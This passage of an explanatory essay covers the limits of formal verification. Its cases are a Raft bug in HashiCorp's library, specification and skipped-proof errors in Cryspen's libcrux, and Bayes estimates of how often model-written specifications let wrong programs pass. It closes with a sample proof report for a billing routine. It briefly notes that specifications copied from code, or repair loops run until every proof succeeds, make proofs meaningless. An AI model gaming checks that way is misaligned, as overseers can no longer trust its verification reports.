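Tolmach and Klaus warned that a proof about a language model's version of a program may not hold for the program itself. A proof about a design may also not hold for the program people write from it, if that program departs from the design.

Raft, a published method for keeping servers in agreement, has a machine-checked proof, but TW Lim and colleagues at Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. The most serious bug they describe is in HashiCorp's library and can occur when a new leader takes over.

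1. Server A leads term 7. Server B has just won the election for term 8, but A doesn't know this yet.
2. A starts to record a client's request as an entry for term 7.
3. A message from B arrives. A separate thread handles it immediately and changes A's term number to 8.
4. A finishes the entry and labels it term 8.
5. B records a different request in the same position, also labeled term 8.

Raft relies on entries with the same position and term being identical, so the servers can now accept different data without detecting the difference. The proof assumes that a server completes each step before starting another. HashiCorp's library breaks that assumption for this one kind of message, presumably to respond faster. The proof of Raft is still valid, but it doesn't cover HashiCorp's program. Lim and colleagues sent the developers a bug report.

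Antithesis's later proofs cover the library's own design, with fixes, but the evidence that the code matches that design still comes from recorded test runs.

As a lighter check for a routine with simple inputs and outputs, Tolmach and Klaus suggest turning the model into an executable program, running it and the original on the same generated inputs, and comparing the results. In the late-fee example, this would reveal the missing sign as soon as the inputs included a customer who had overpaid.

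### Proofs that the build skipped

If a specification is wrong and the code is right, the proof should fail and alert someone. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes a case where it didn't. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library that implements ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and is meant to resist quantum computers.

One step of ML-KEM expands a compressed number x of d bits and rounds the result. The standard and Cryspen's specification differed in one term:

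standard: (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down.

For d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives 1665, but the specification gives 2496. Somebody had apparently used 1664, which belongs in the formula for the reverse step, in both formulas. The code followed the standard. A second specification omitted a conversion that the code performed correctly. The third error was in a proof, which relied on the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

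Cryspen's build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. One of the modules was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default. Yet a status file in the library listed the modules as fully verified, so users who relied on it were trusting proofs that the normal build had not checked.

The dispute had begun a week earlier, when Symbolic Software published five other vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, answered on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argued that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that the bugs he discussed were outside them. He wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." Symbolic Software published the three errors above in response, so his article doesn't address them.

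Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before the company accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the library and found no automatic process that turned on the slow proofs. Bhargavan also said Cryspen had started revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the specification of a multiplication instruction. The proofs for some Intel processors relied on this false specification, so they could not be trusted. The post also described two errors in the running code of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Cryspen fixed both in March and credited the finder. Cryspen's security advisory lists several earlier fixes and credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with first reporting one of the problems.

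Symbolic Software sells security services and has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check the rounding error by hand. In both cases where an ML-KEM specification was wrong, the code was right, so the error didn't harm users directly. But someone might later break the code by "correcting" it to match the specification.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counted 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

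Experts make such errors too. Bhargavan reports that HACL*, an older library he helped develop, twice had bugs in its high-level specifications during nine years of use. That is a good record for 245,000 lines of verified source code, though the developers could work from published algorithms.

### How much a successful proof should reassure an owner

These cases show how false assurance arises but not how often. Applying Bayes' rule to Wang and colleagues' counts gives a rough estimate for specifications that models wrote from a requirement and the code. The researchers didn't make this estimate themselves.

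Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, a the share of wrong programs that pass verification, and b the share of correct programs that pass. The probability that a verified program is wrong is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

For GPT-5.5, a is 33/903, or about 3.7%, and b is 126/500, or 25.2%. Suppose a company has 1,000 routines and half are wrong. About 18 wrong routines and 126 correct ones will pass, so about 13% of the verified routines are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, about 4 wrong routines and 227 correct ones will pass, and the figure drops to 1.6%.

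| Specifications | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Chance a verified program is wrong, if half are wrong | The same, if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 13% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, programs with branches but no loops | 35 of 59 | 9 of 121 | 11% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 33% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 39% | 6.5% |
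| Copied from the code | All, if the proofs can be completed | All, if the proofs can be completed | 50% | 10% |

A specification that copies the code passes right and wrong programs alike. Then a and b are equal and cancel out, leaving w, the share of programs that were wrong to begin with, so the proof gives no evidence about whether the program does what was intended. A repair loop that continues until every proof succeeds has the same effect.

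A failed proof is also weak evidence that a routine is wrong. If 10% of the routines are wrong and GPT-5.5 writes the specifications, a routine whose proof fails has about a 12.5% chance of being wrong, only slightly higher than before the attempt. Most failures happen because the model or the verifier couldn't complete a proof of a correct program.

Small error rates also add up. If a system has 100 verified routines and each has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 80%. But the errors may not be independent, because one misunderstanding about fractions of a cent can affect every routine that handles money.

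These numbers, like the study's other results, come from contest programs, so a company's own rates could be better or much worse. The owner of an old system also rarely knows what share of its routines are wrong.

### What a proof report must state

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead name the verified properties. He also wants every such claim to list what is proven, what is not and what readers have to trust. He argues that anyone can check a bug report, but the definitions behind a proof are hard to check, and one mistake in them can undo the proof. Anthropic stated limits of this kind when it published its October proofs.

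For a legacy system, the report also has to give the source of each rule. It should state the property, the assumptions, the unresolved doubts, who approved the specification and what to monitor in use. Given the libcrux case, it should also state when the proof last ran with no part skipped.

Suppose the head of billing has put off the decision about day 30, and the specification leaves that day open. The report on the late-fee routine could look like this.

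| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property proved | For balances and days late of zero or more, type G customers pay nothing. Others pay nothing before day 30. After day 30 they pay 1.5% of the balance, cut to whole cents, up to 25.00. On day 30, the specification allows either 0.00 or the normal charge. |
| Examples | An ordinary customer who owes 1,000.00 pays 0.00 at 29 days and 15.00 at 45 days. |
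| Code covered | The source code of the routine now in use. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, the monthly job or the ledger. |
| Last full run | Date, version of the code and version of the verifier. No skipped proofs. |
| Sources | The 2003 manual and the code agree on the rate, the cap, the exemption and cutting to whole cents. A 2015 reply to a complaint also supports the cap. |
| Assumptions | The due date counts as day 0 (checked). The routine never receives a negative balance (not checked, and the ledger contains some). Type G includes only customers who should be exempt (in doubt because of a garden center). |
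| Unresolved | The manual has a fee on day 30, and the code doesn't. The company charges 0.00 for now. This affected 130 of 10,000 recorded calls. |
| Approved by | The head of billing, for the rules and examples. A programmer who didn't write the specification, for the match between the rules and the formulas. Names and dates for both. |
| Monitor | Negative balances sent to the routine, new type G customers, accounts billed at exactly 30 days, and complaints about late fees. Review day 30 on a fixed date. |

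A manager who needs a one-sentence summary could write, "Except on day 30, the routine charges the late fee in our manual, provided that the balance isn't negative and the customer type is right." This is longer than "the routine is verified", but it lets the next reader see what could still be wrong.

Monitoring matters most for the assumptions that the team couldn't prove. The monthly job can check each balance before calling the routine and list any negative ones for a person to review. The team should also decide whether the run continues after the job finds a negative balance. Ariane 5's navigation unit detected its error and shut down, as its specification required. For late fees, it would be better to skip the account and continue.

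Someone should also tell the team when a law, a contract or the company's policy changes. A new limit on late fees could make the specification wrong, and the proof would still succeed.
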